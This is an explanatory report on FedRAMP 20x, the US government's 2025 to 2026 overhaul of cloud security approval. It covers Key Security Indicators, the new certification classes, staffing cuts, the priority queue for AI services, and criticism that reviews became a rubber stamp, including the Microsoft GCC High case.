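# FedRAMP 20x: the 2025 overhaul of how the US government approves cloud services

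## How cloud approval worked before 2025, and what GSA announced

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government programme that assesses the security of commercial cloud services before federal agencies use them. Companies run these services, which range from rented computing power to finished applications such as help-desk tools, and agencies use them over a network. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for the government, runs the programme. In March 2025 GSA announced an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x, which uses a short list of security outcomes, checked mostly by software, instead of long written security packages. 20x began as a pilot and became a regular path to approval under the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a rulebook dated 24 June 2026.

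Under federal information security law, every agency head is responsible for the agency's data, including data on a company's servers. Without a shared programme, each agency that wanted the same product would have to examine the same servers and ask the vendor the same questions. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one examination. GSA describes this approach as "do once, use many times", according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. By April 2023, FedRAMP had authorized 300 services, and the 24 major agencies had used those authorizations 1,478 times, or about five times per service.

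Agencies share the assessment, but each still makes its own decision, so there are two approvals with similar names. FedRAMP's approval, called an "authorization" until May 2026 and a "certification" since, means that a service has completed the programme's process. An authorization to operate (ATO) is one agency's decision to accept the risk of using the service. A provider needs FedRAMP's approval once and an ATO from every agency it sells to.

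### One provider's route through Rev5

Suppose a small company sells scheduling software and wants federal customers. Before 2025 its main route was Rev5, named after revision 5 of SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a single safeguard or procedure. The set of controls a provider must meet depends on whether a breach could do limited harm to an agency (Low), serious harm (Moderate), or severe or catastrophic harm (High). About three quarters of the agency uses that GAO counted were at Moderate, so suppose the company aims for that level.

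The company must first find an agency sponsor, meaning an agency that wants the product enough to be the first to review it in full. The company may pay for a preliminary readiness assessment to show agencies that it is a serious candidate. Once an agency agrees, FedRAMP's office holds a kick-off meeting with the company and the agency.

The company then finishes its system security plan, which describes how it meets each required control. This takes engineering as well as writing. Two providers told GAO they had to change how their services encrypted data to meet a federal cryptography standard. Another already had security documents but had to write entirely new ones because FedRAMP accepts only its own templates.

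The provider then hires and pays an independent assessor, a private firm that FedRAMP recognises and calls a third-party assessment organization (3PAO). With the agency's input, the assessor draws up a test plan, carries out the tests and reports the results. The provider responds with a "plan of action and milestones", a schedule for dealing with the weaknesses the assessor found. The security plan, test plan, test report and repair schedule make up the authorization package.

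The sponsor reviews the package, sends questions back to the company and the assessor, weighs the remaining risk and issues its ATO. FedRAMP then does its own final review. If the company fixes any problems FedRAMP finds, FedRAMP lists the service as authorized on its public Marketplace.

A second agency can use the same package to issue its own ATO with far less work. Since 2022 the law has required that agency to presume the assessment is adequate at or below the approved level of harm, unless it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient". But Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia said in a summer 2026 interview, Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*, that companies still report redoing parts of their FedRAMP work for individual agencies.

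After authorization, a provider must also report on its security between assessments and be reassessed every year. Before making a "significant change" to the product, it needs another outside assessment and then approval. In December 2023, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the wait for such a change was 4 to 12 months. A company that updates its commercial product every week can hardly work under those rules, and many providers kept a separate government version. According to FedRAMP, nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused version of this kind, which it described as more expensive and lower in quality than the commercial original.

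For years, a company without a sponsor could seek approval only through the Joint Authorization Board (JAB), made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The board reviewed a limited number of services, chosen partly by how widely agencies already used them.

### The 2022 law and the 2024 memo

FedRAMP operated for eleven years under an OMB memo of 8 December 2011. The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 23 December 2022 gave it a basis in statute and replaced the JAB with a FedRAMP Board, which sets requirements but does not approve individual services. The text of the act that FedRAMP publishes gave GSA until 23 December 2023 to "establish a means for the automation of security assessments and reviews". GAO reported in January 2024 that FedRAMP was still buying the automation technology, and FedRAMP's acting director expected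 full integration to take up to a year after the purchase.

The Act also has a sunset clause which, as FedRAMP reproduces it, removes the FedRAMP sections from the US Code on 23 December 2027, five years after enactment. The duty to presume an existing assessment adequate would end then too. The 2011 memo could not replace those sections because OMB has since rescinded it. Walkinshaw expects Congress to take up renewal in 2027.

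OMB rescinded the old memo on 25 July 2024, when its director under President Biden, Shalanda Young, issued memo M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*. Young (2024) told GSA to automate the process "wherever possible". GSA had 18 months to start receiving security evidence as machine-readable data, which excluded PDF and Word files, and agencies had 24 months to equip themselves to read it. The memo also created a "program authorization", which FedRAMP's director signs and which needs no agency sponsor. Young also told FedRAMP to accept commercial security certifications where it could, and to let providers change their products without asking permission each time.

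Most of what GSA announced in March 2025 was already official policy when the Trump administration took office that January. FedRAMP's *Timeline* likewise describes 20x as a path based on the authority and goals of the Act and the memo.

### The programme in late 2024

FedRAMP authorized 49 services in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September, and 348 in total since its founding, according to FedRAMP's *Industry Engagement Kit* (2025). Young's memo had described a marketplace with "many thousands" of services.

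In a September 2025 blog post, FedRAMP (2025) described itself as having been "a program operating in crisis" at that point. Final reviews were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 in the new fiscal year, so clearing the queue would take nearly two years at that rate. A new applicant could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor at all. The JAB had stopped work for most of a year, and GSA had announced the JAB's dissolution in May 2024, before anything existed to replace it. The program authorization in Young's memo was meant to fill the gap, but FedRAMP still had to build it from scratch with a shrinking budget.

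These numbers come from FedRAMP itself, which published them at the end of a year in which it reported clearing the backlog, so a bleak starting point would have made its progress look better. But the complaints predate the post. Gerry Connolly, the Democratic congressman who wrote the 2022 Act, said in July 2024 that FedRAMP was "in limbo". Nancy Mace, a Republican, used the same word that September about the companies that had put time and money into the JAB route before it closed.

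There is better independent evidence on cost than on delay. For its 2024 report, GAO questioned six agencies and 13 providers about authorizations from 2020 to 2022. Agencies estimated that sponsoring one service had cost them between $12,000 and $706,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs put its average at about $380,000 and had sponsored 27 services, for a total of roughly $10 million. Eight providers gave estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

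Those ranges are wide partly because people counted different costs. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while the $3 million reported by a small business included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. OMB had never told agencies how to track the cost of sponsorship, and GAO warned that without consistent data nobody could tell whether a reform had made the process cheaper. As a result, there is no reliable earlier figure against which to check any later claim of savings from 20x.

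GAO collected complaints about delays but no data on how long they lasted. One provider had waited several months for the JAB to answer a question about the status of its review. Officials at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services said that FedRAMP was slow to review services after the agency had issued its ATO. Four providers, two of them small businesses, had struggled to find a sponsor because agencies wanted their products but did not want to review them. GAO cautioned that its sample was too small to generalise from. The sample also probably understates the sponsor problem, because GAO drew it from authorized services and so missed companies that never found a sponsor.

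Agencies sometimes used cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP's shared review. In GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of the 24 major agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP, and one was running 90 cloud services outside it. Nine agencies still reported unauthorised services in early fiscal year 2023. GAO blamed weak monitoring by OMB. The agencies it asked gave reasons such as specialised needs and services older than FedRAMP, so slow approvals are at most part of the explanation.

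### The announcement of 24 March 2025

Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director since summer 2024, presented 20x at an industry event on 24 March 2025. "FedRAMP is so expensive and burdensome right now that most companies never consider it," Waterman told the audience (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA launches FedRAMP revamp*). Waterman had led engineering teams at software companies before joining the US Digital Service, a government technology team, in 2019. GSA put Waterman on leave around the start of August 2026 after comments about the hiring preference for veterans, and had reversed that by 26 August (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave*).

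The initiative had five goals, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine set out in *FedRAMP 20x Initiative Promises Major Changes for Federal Cloud Service Providers*:

1. Automate the validation of at least 80% of the security requirements, where Rev5 requires a written explanation for every control.
2. Let providers reuse the commercial security frameworks and policies that they already have.
3. Replace most outside oversight after approval with continuous automated monitoring.
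4. Have providers and agencies deal with each other directly, with FedRAMP less often in between.
5. Replace annual assessments with automated checks, and stop requiring approval for significant changes that follow an established process.

The 80% target was new. It counts requirements without weighing them, so the remaining 20% could account for much of the work or risk. The target was based on a new unit of assessment, the Key Security Indicator, which FedRAMP was to develop with public working groups.

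GSA promised in its press release that new services would get approval "in weeks instead of years", but the weeks and the years may not cover the same steps. In FedRAMP's account of the old system, the two to three years cover the entire process for a provider that has found a sponsor, including the sponsor's own review. When FedRAMP restated its target in September 2025, it promised a decision within 30 days of receiving a finished package. By then, a provider has already done its engineering and paid its assessor. It is fairer to compare the 30 days with the old final review of one to two years, which would still be a very large improvement.

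GSA also dropped the sponsor requirement for "simple, low-impact service offerings". Waterman said at the event that sponsorship would eventually end altogether, according to FedScoop's *GSA unveils FedRAMP revamp with automation, private sector in mind*. Under 20x, the scheduling company would send its evidence straight to FedRAMP and appear on the Marketplace before it had a federal customer. Each agency would still have to issue an ATO before using the software. 20x removes the sponsor's full review before FedRAMP's approval, so the assessor, FedRAMP and the automated checks have to make up for it.

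The requirements did not change at once for companies already on the old path, Rev5. In a launch-day post, FedRAMP (2025) called Rev5 the "sole active path" to authorization and said it planned no changes to it. But FedRAMP's own role in Rev5 did change that month, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted. FedRAMP stopped "triple check" reviews, which repeated the work of the assessor and the agency, and from then on confirmed only that a package was complete. It also stopped giving new technical guidance on Rev5 and handed the monitoring of former JAB services to the agencies that used them.

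FedRAMP described the end of those reviews as a return to its statutory role, since the law leaves decisions about risk to each agency. The Act does allow some discretion, since it asks GSA to oversee continuous monitoring only "as appropriate". Young's memo is harder to reconcile with the change, because it calls for an expert programme capable of "rigorous reviews" and a standard level of monitoring support for every authorized service. The March 2025 plan carried out the memo's aims on automation but went against them on central review.

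Connolly objected within hours that the administration had not consulted Congress, and called this a "radical departure" from past practice. Connolly objected to the procedure more than the direction, since Connolly's own Act had required the automation. Connolly also asked for "clear assurance" that the new process would produce rigorous security, but FedRAMP could give little assurance in March 2025 because the process did not yet exist.

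## The case for replacing documents with automated checks

A Rev5 package describes a service as it was at the time of writing. The provider may change the service many times before the next annual assessment, so the description becomes outdated. FedRAMP 20x therefore calls for evidence from the running system, collected by software that checks it every few days.

In many companies, a compliance department documents security after the engineers have finished. In *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, a draft rule released for comment in 2025, FedRAMP argued that "it simply takes too long and costs too much" to change a system and then wait for a separate department to audit the change. It wanted providers to write their security objectives into code, so that the tools engineers already use to release software would encourage or enforce them. FedRAMP conceded that this creates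 "an additional burden" for providers, but expected the checks to be valuable to their commercial customers too.

FedRAMP also made a legal argument in its first draft of the new requirements, in April 2025. The 2022 Act calls for automating the assessments and reviews themselves, and FedRAMP argued that automatically generating and reviewing documents would not satisfy it. Earlier automation projects had mostly produced the same documents faster. FedRAMP also claimed, as something for the pilot to test, that software could do most of the assessment of a simple "cloud-native" service (one built mainly from a large cloud provider's ready-made components) if nobody had to explain each control in prose.

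### Key Security Indicators

The new requirements are Key Security Indicators (KSIs), each of which states a security outcome in one sentence. FedRAMP (2025) listed 51 of them for the first pilot, known as Phase One, in ten themes ranging from network design to staff training. Typical entries are "Have denial of service protection", "Perform system backups aligned with recovery objectives" and "Encrypt all federal and sensitive information at rest". Information "at rest" is information in storage.

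A one-sentence KSI can stand for several controls in the NIST catalogue. At the Moderate level, FedRAMP's *RFC-0014 Phase Two Key Security Indicators* maps the encryption KSI to eight controls and enhancements, including protecting stored information (SC-28), encrypting backups (CP-9(8)), encrypting mobile devices (AC-19(5)) and knowing where information is kept (CM-12). One KSI about limiting what accounts can do covers 39 controls and enhancements, while the one about running a vulnerability disclosure programme covers a single enhancement. The number of KSIs therefore gives little idea of how much work they involve.

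FedRAMP justifies the grouping by citing NIST guidance, which lets organisations combine controls that serve a common purpose into a "capability". But under the passage FedRAMP cites, assessments should also account for all the controls in a capability. If the consultancy Elevate is right, 20x is looser in practice. Elevate's *FedRAMP 20X Assessment*, an account of a FedRAMP working group session in May 2026, describes the control mappings as context for assessors, not a checklist.

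FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 KSIs. According to Elevate's *FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification Rules Reference*, all 46 apply to Class C, which replaced Moderate. Five are labeled "Optional" and match the five that the 2025 draft reserved for Moderate, so Class B, which replaced Low, appears to have 41 required KSIs and five optional ones.

FedRAMP had reached 60 KSIs before cutting the list to 46, but it mostly just relabeled the ones it removed. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), published with a preview of the rules in May, shows that ten KSIs became ordinary rules, four training KSIs became one, and a KSI on multi-factor login merged into another. FedRAMP warned there that fewer KSIs doesn't mean few rules, since more than 150 other rules apply to providers. Elevate counts 158 for Class C. Assessors must also check each applicable rule, which FedRAMP admits makes the assessment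 considerably broader, though it expects most of the added checks to be quick.

### An illustrative check: encryption at rest

For example, the invented scheduling company from the previous section might want to show that it meets the encryption KSI as worded in the 2025 list.

1. The company writes a pass rule. A data store passes if encryption is on and the company controls the key and has replaced it within the past year.
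2. Its software asks the hosting provider's management interface for a list of every database, file store, disk and backup in the company's accounts. The list has 400 entries.
3. The software tests each entry against the rule. 398 pass and two fail.
4. It publishes a dated file, in a format that other software can read, with the rule, the totals and the names of the two stores that failed.
5. The company handles the two failures as vulnerabilities, with a deadline for dealing with them, and the software runs again a few days later.

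The independent assessor then examines the check itself. The 2025 draft required assessors to evaluate how complete and effective the provider's validation was, and prohibited them from relying on screenshots except to judge the process that produced them. The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), require assessors to review the security measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate. For the scheduling company, the assessor might find that the software searches only one of the three regions where the company stores data, or that it counts a data store as passing when the query fails.

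FedRAMP also distinguishes between whether a security measure is in place and whether it works. In its firewall example, the provider shows first that the blocking rules exist and then that the firewall is blocking traffic. The equivalent for encryption would be to try to read a stored file from an account that isn't authorized to use the key.

This is much better evidence than a paragraph stating that the company encrypts its data. It covers every store on the list, it is days old, and an outsider can repeat it. But it has gaps. If an engineer once copied customer records into a test account that the software cannot access, that store is missing from the inventory, and the result stays at 398 out of 400 however often the check runs. The total also counts every store equally, although one of the two failures could hold most of the agency data. And an intruder who logs in with a real employee's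 password may be able to read the data despite the encryption.

Other requirements cover part of the inventory problem. One 2026 KSI requires providers to generate inventories automatically from "authoritative sources", which should catch a database that somebody forgot to list. Class C providers also need at least two automated methods for each KSI. If the scheduling company's second method compared its inventory with its hosting bill, it might well find the test account. But a second scan of the same 400 stores would miss it too, and the rule doesn't require the methods to use different data.

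The provider also writes the pass rule, which matters more now than it did in 2025 because the corresponding 2026 KSI is broader: "Information is encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification". Software cannot test "otherwise secured" until somebody defines it. A provider could choose a definition that all 400 stores pass, and only the assessor or FedRAMP could call it too weak.

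### KSIs that software can hardly test

Another KSI on the Phase One list required "a dedicated staff and budget for security", in proportion to the size and risk of the service. Querying a cloud system can't show whether a security team is big enough. FedRAMP accepted written statements about budgets or staff numbers for Low authorizations, but for Moderate ones it wanted automated proof that security staff take part in everyday operations. Software could, for instance, count the code changes the security team had reviewed, but an overworked team that approved everything might also have a high count.

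The 2026 list splits this KSI in two. One reads "Executive support for achieving the provider's security goals is persistently reviewed and demonstrated", and the other concerns the effectiveness of security spending. The Class C requirement of two automated methods applies to both. Here the rule may well produce numbers that are easy to collect but only loosely related to security.

More than half of the 46 KSIs now contain the words "persistently reviewed". For example, "Have denial of service protection" has become a requirement to keep reviewing how effective that protection is. FedRAMP describes the new wording as "outcome language", but many of these KSIs describe an activity. A provider could review weak protection every week and satisfy the literal text. Assessors must test whether measures have their intended effect, which is supposed to prevent this.

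Critics can also object that some KSIs were too vague to test. The usual example is "Apply zero trust design principles". Zero trust means that a system should not trust a user or device merely because it is already inside the network, and two competent engineers could disagree about whether a product follows this principle. FedRAMP partly agreed. In RFC-0014 it proposed changes to KSIs that had been "ineffective, unclear, or insufficient", and replaced this one with "Design identity and access management systems that assume resources will be compromised". Judging by the controls it covers, the closest KSI on the 2026 list is about ensuring that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". Software can help check this, for example by comparing the permissions each account has with the ones it uses.

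FedRAMP's April 2025 draft deliberately set no rules on evidence, so that providers could invent their own methods during the pilots. The later draft on validation required each provider to state "clear pass/fail criteria" for every KSI, for an assessor to check. I think letting providers set their own criteria is reasonable for a pilot, but it makes results hard to compare, because two providers can pass the same KSI with tests of very different difficulty. An agency therefore has to read the criteria as well as the result. How deeply assessors should test also became an open question during the pilots.

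### The supporting rules

KSIs are useful only if the checks cover the right systems and somebody acts on the results. Four sets of rules deal with this.

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the provider to identify every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Later checks will not cover any system the provider wrongly leaves out. An earlier FedRAMP draft excluded most metadata, such as technical records about the service, from the scope. In Phase One, providers had to apply all KSIs to everything in scope. The 2026 text changes that rule from a "MUST" to a "SHOULD", so a provider may depart from it after weighing the consequences and documenting its decision.

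In February 2026 the FedRAMP Board approved wide use of notifications in place of the old requests for permission to change a service. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls the old permission rule one of the largest incentives for building separate government versions. Routine changes now need no formal notice. For "adaptive" changes, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires notice within ten business days after finishing the work. Larger "transformative" changes still need 30 days' notice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP can bring back prior approval for a provider under a corrective action plan.

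**Vulnerability response.** Most Rev5 providers ran a monthly scan for known software flaws. The new rules cover any weakness, including an out-of-date statement in the provider's security record, and recommend ("SHOULD") response times based on how dangerous the weakness is. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets a target of two days for a Class C provider to reduce or remove a weakness in the most serious category if attackers can probably exploit it over the internet. The target is four days if they can probably exploit it but cannot reach it from the internet, and 16 days if they probably cannot exploit it. Class B providers get twice as long in each case.

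The vulnerability rules become mandatory for both Rev5 and 20x on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP had planned to wait until June 2027, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive on 10 June 2026 that made monthly scanning inadequate. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that is still not following the rules after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). *FedRAMP NTC-0014*, by Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud providers, reports that critics fear a race "to satisfy automation and reporting requirements without materially improving security outcomes". The deadline makes that fear more credible, because a provider short of time will probably build the reports first.

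Providers post their evidence on a "trust center", a site where agencies can read it. The public part must be in JSON, a common data format, so that agencies' software can collect it. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires a provider that refuses an agency access to give notice within five days. Quarterly reports replace the old monthly submissions.

### What Classes A to D require

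The Consolidated Rules for 2026 put these requirements into four classes. The table shows the 20x version, taken from the certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June and from the vulnerability rules.

| Class | Older level | Independent assessment before applying | Automated methods per KSI | Software checks of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | Optional, but needs a recent outside audit | Optional | Monthly, recommended |
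| B | Low | Required, at most 3 months old | At least 1, recommended | Every 7 days |
| C | Moderate | Required, at most 3 months old | At least 2, required | Every 3 days |
| D | High | Required, at most 3 months old | At least 4, required | No 20x interval set |

Class A relies mainly on an existing outside assessment, which must be from the past 12 months and done under Rev5, GovRAMP (a similar programme for state and local governments) or SOC 2 Type II (a common commercial security audit). The provider must also explain how it meets seven KSIs, on subjects such as logging changes, managing accounts and restricting network traffic. It has two years from its first Marketplace listing to show that it has scheduled an assessment for a higher class.

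Applications opened on 3 August 2026 for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Class D is not yet open under 20x. FedScoop reported that the Class D pilot was due between October 2026 and March 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

On paper, the Class C rule exceeds the 2025 target of automating 80% of requirements because it requires automated methods for every KSI. But FedRAMP retreated from its March 2025 plan to replace annual assessments with automated checks. The 2025 draft would have limited repeat assessments to whatever had changed since the last one, but the final rules require an independent assessment of all KSIs for Class C at least once a year, alongside automated checks every few days. They also keep written explanations, in a "Security Decision Record" that sets out how the provider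 meets each rule and what the assessor found.

### How FedRAMP wrote the rules

FedRAMP began with four public working groups, which it announced along with 20x in March 2025:

- **Rev 5 Continuous Monitoring** dealt with how existing providers report on their security after approval.
- **Automating Assessment** discussed how providers could put KSIs into practice and test them with software.
- **Applying Existing Frameworks** looked at reusing commercial security standards and audits.
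- **Continuous Reporting** worked on how providers would keep supplying current security data.

Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP who now works for the security company Zscaler, thought the initiative was "born out of a necessity" because the programme had lost its contractors and part of its budget (Friedman, 2025, *FedRAMP program to leverage industry expertise as work begins on determining ways*). The groups were small. By FedRAMP's own count (FedRAMP, 2025), after eight weeks the busiest, on Rev5 monitoring, had 110 users and the quietest, on reporting, had 45. Those figures do not separate agency staff from employees of the companies the rules would govern. At the end of May 2025, FedRAMP merged the four groups into two, one for Rev5 and one for 20x.

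FedRAMP also published its drafts as formal requests for comment, made emailed comments public and ran open discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. It reported that it had incorporated hundreds of comments into the first standards. The April 2025 draft of the KSI list required providers to build their products as "micro-services", or many small linked programs. The version used in the pilot required only a design that limits how far an intruder can get, which allowed products built in other ways. FedRAMP did not attribute the change to any particular comment.

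FedRAMP credited a GitHub user with a smaller change to the Consolidated Rules (*Changelog*, 2026). The rules originally gave existing providers a grace period that lasted until their first independent assessment "completed" after a set date. A provider could have begun an assessment under the old rules and finished it under the new ones. The day after releasing the rules, FedRAMP changed "completed" to "started".

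The public had less time to comment on some of the larger parts. The preview of 4 May 2026 still had no text for the Security Decision Record rules, and FedRAMP issued the final version seven weeks later.

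## The push for speed, and the objection that too few people are checking

The Trump administration has argued for 20x mainly on grounds of speed and cost. In GSA's launch announcement of March 2025, Stephen Ehikian, then its acting administrator, linked the overhaul to "cutting waste" and said agencies would get new technology now, "not months or years down the road". Carrie Lee, a Veterans Affairs official on the FedRAMP Board, predicted lower costs for vendors and more competition among them. In a July post, FedRAMP (2025) said the new administration had told it six months earlier to show "significant, demonstrable progress within six months". The post listed that progress, starting with more than 100 newly approved services.

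On 24 September 2025, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer (CIO), told an industry event that OMB was "fully committed" to 20x, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Barbaccia, a former Palantir employee, had dealt with FedRAMP earlier in his career and called it "a pain in the butt", as Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* reported. He also said that agency CIOs were drawing up a "top-tier list" of the products they most wanted, which included conversational AI, so that companies would not have to guess what the government would buy.

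### The priority queue for AI

By then AI already had its own queue. On 12 August 2025 the CIO Council, which brings together the agencies' technology chiefs, urgently asked the FedRAMP Board to put conversational AI services first. FedRAMP (2025) published the terms on 18 August. The queue is for AI that federal workers would use routinely, and a service must meet five criteria:

- It has the features large organisations expect, such as single sign-on and different access rights for different roles.
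- It keeps customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the 24 major agencies want it, or the CIO Council has recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing catalogue of government-wide contracts.
- The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months of joining the queue.

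Companies in the queue had to meet the same submission requirements as others in the first 20x pilot, but they could apply at any time and got extra help beforehand. Later, FedRAMP (2026) restricted the Moderate pilot to a few groups, including the prioritised AI services. FedRAMP and its Board promised extra support after approval "to encourage adoption", so the office that reviews these products also promotes them.

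The first entrant was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP listed on 2 September with a plan to complete a Low authorization by early November. At the end of December, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) still listed the first three priority authorizations as expected in January 2026. A government shutdown in October and early November probably explains part of the delay.

The Biden administration had also prioritized AI services. In June 2024, GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) invited providers of generative AI to apply for priority review, in response to Biden's executive order on AI. Those services still had to complete the normal FedRAMP process. FedRAMP removed the framework for priority review from its website on 28 January 2025, citing Trump's order rescinding earlier executive orders, according to FedRAMP's changelog (2026). The 2025 queue differed mainly in that it sent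 companies through 20x, which required no agency sponsor.

GSA (2025) presented the new queue as a way to "deliver on President Trump's AI Action Plan", the White House's AI strategy. It described its OneGov purchasing deals the same way. Under those deals, OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their products to agencies for $1 in the weeks before the queue opened, FedScoop reported. GSA had also just added ChatGPT, Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini to the Schedule, which met one of the five criteria. An agency could now get a leading chatbot for almost nothing but still had to authorize it, which probably increased the pressure on FedRAMP. GSA acknowledged that the "intense focus" on approvals would delay the programme's other projects.

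OpenAI and several other AI companies have since gained 20x approval, but it is harder to tell how much agencies use the products. FedRAMP wrote in November 2026 that services from the pilots had "already seen wide-scale usage across government" but that it lacked the data to demonstrate this, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). The main benefit the administration promised was greater use of good commercial technology, which FedRAMP cannot yet measure.

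### More approvals with fewer staff

While the administration was asking for faster approvals, FedRAMP was losing most of its staff. It went from 80 people to 20 by July 2025, then rose to 28 by September, according to figures Waterman gave Federal News Network and Nextgov/FCW. Its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million during fiscal year 2025, with $10 million planned for the next year. Waterman hoped to have 43 people in fiscal year 2026, but in March 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica counted only about two dozen.

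ProPublica blames the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, for the cuts to FedRAMP's staff and budget. In a September 2025 post, FedRAMP attributed part of the lost money to having used up the pandemic relief funds that had supplemented its budget. Neither account separates the effects of the two causes.

FedRAMP nevertheless approved far more services in fiscal year 2025. By its own count, it completed 131 Rev5 authorizations and 13 under 20x, up from 49 in total the year before. GSA credited 20x and the wider modernisation effort, in an August 2025 press release, with cutting authorization times from over a year to about five weeks. But about nine in ten of the year's approvals went through Rev5, so the automated checks in 20x can explain very little of the improvement.

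FedRAMP's September post offers a better explanation. In about December 2024 it moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and the Board changed the purpose of the final review. Reviewers would make sure that agencies had the information to weigh the risks, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk". Both changes came before the change of administration and most of the cuts. The end of "triple check" reviews in March 2025 went further, leaving agencies to assess risk without the FedRAMP office's input, as Baxtresser, Jefcoat and colleagues told clients of the law firm Latham & Watkins.

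Narrower reviews do no harm if the earlier ones were sound, but around 2020, according to ProPublica, GAO found that agency reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had approved many packages despite missing details. As a result, FedRAMP began examining new packages more closely, which suggests that its review did not always duplicate the agency's.

Waterman has presented the smaller central office as partly deliberate. At the March 2025 launch, he said 20x would move FedRAMP away from plans "to centralize authority and services" in its own office, so it could set standards and let companies build the tools (Nextgov/FCW). FedRAMP had already spent millions of dollars on a government-wide compliance platform, and later judged that the platform would probably have failed for lack of money.

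Waterman has acknowledged that 28 people were too few, telling an industry event in September 2025 that the shortage "will affect our ability to deliver, full stop". FedRAMP had received too many applications for its first pilot, and too many of them were poor. "We didn't have the staff for it," Waterman said at the same event, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Five fellows and graduates of the US Digital Corps, a scheme for early-career technologists, provided some help. FedRAMP (2025) reported that they were working on 20x packages with its experienced reviewers.

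That autumn, FedRAMP called its ability to hire and keep qualified staff its "single biggest risk". In March 2026 it began recruiting for a new FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service. The problem remained in July, when Waterman wrote on LinkedIn that the office needed experienced technologists and that federal hiring was "terribly broken". Will reports that this post led GSA to put Waterman on leave. As Waterman returned, the federal CIO was about to leave government, according to *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles* (Robles, 2026).

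### The rubber-stamp charge

ProPublica's investigation of March 2026 makes the most serious case against the smaller FedRAMP. People who had worked for the programme told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. They argued that agencies often lack the staff to review a service thoroughly, so if FedRAMP does not do so either, the government depends on the company's own claims and on an assessor the company pays. GSA replied that FedRAMP now works with "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms".

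Some of this is hard to verify, because the investigation's detailed evidence is about a product FedRAMP approved before the cuts. Waterman's complaint about poor applications also suggests that FedRAMP was reviewing at least the pilot packages critically. The criticism of the assessors has better support.

A provider chooses its own assessor and can switch to another next time. FedRAMP knew this could make assessors reluctant to report bad news, and it encouraged them to share in confidence any concerns they would not raise with their clients or put in an official report. People who worked with the programme told ProPublica that these private warnings exposed problems the government might otherwise have missed, but they also admitted that an independent assessor should not need a private channel.

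GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about the private warnings. It said assessors should record problems as formal findings, which gives the provider a chance to fix them. It also denied that the payment arrangement creates "an inherent conflict of interest" for assessors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. That may be true of good assessors, but the confidential warnings suggest that some did not feel free to report problems openly.

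Even a conscientious assessor can miss problems that a company hides. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, who allegedly concealed a cloud platform's defects from its assessors and told colleagues to hide its true state during demonstrations. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which reported the matter itself, faces no charges. 20x should make this kind of deception harder because assessors must examine the checks and, where appropriate, the code behind them, but it does not change the payment arrangement.

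### Microsoft's GCC High

The investigation centres on Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. FedRAMP approved it under Rev5 on 26 December 2024, three months before GSA announced 20x. ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

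The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessment and its own review. The package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show each step data takes between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft said drawing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. After several months, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption began and ended. According to the reviewers, Amazon and Google routinely provided the level of detail requested.

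Two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, used the private channel. A former reviewer said both "readily admitted" that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pressed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan.

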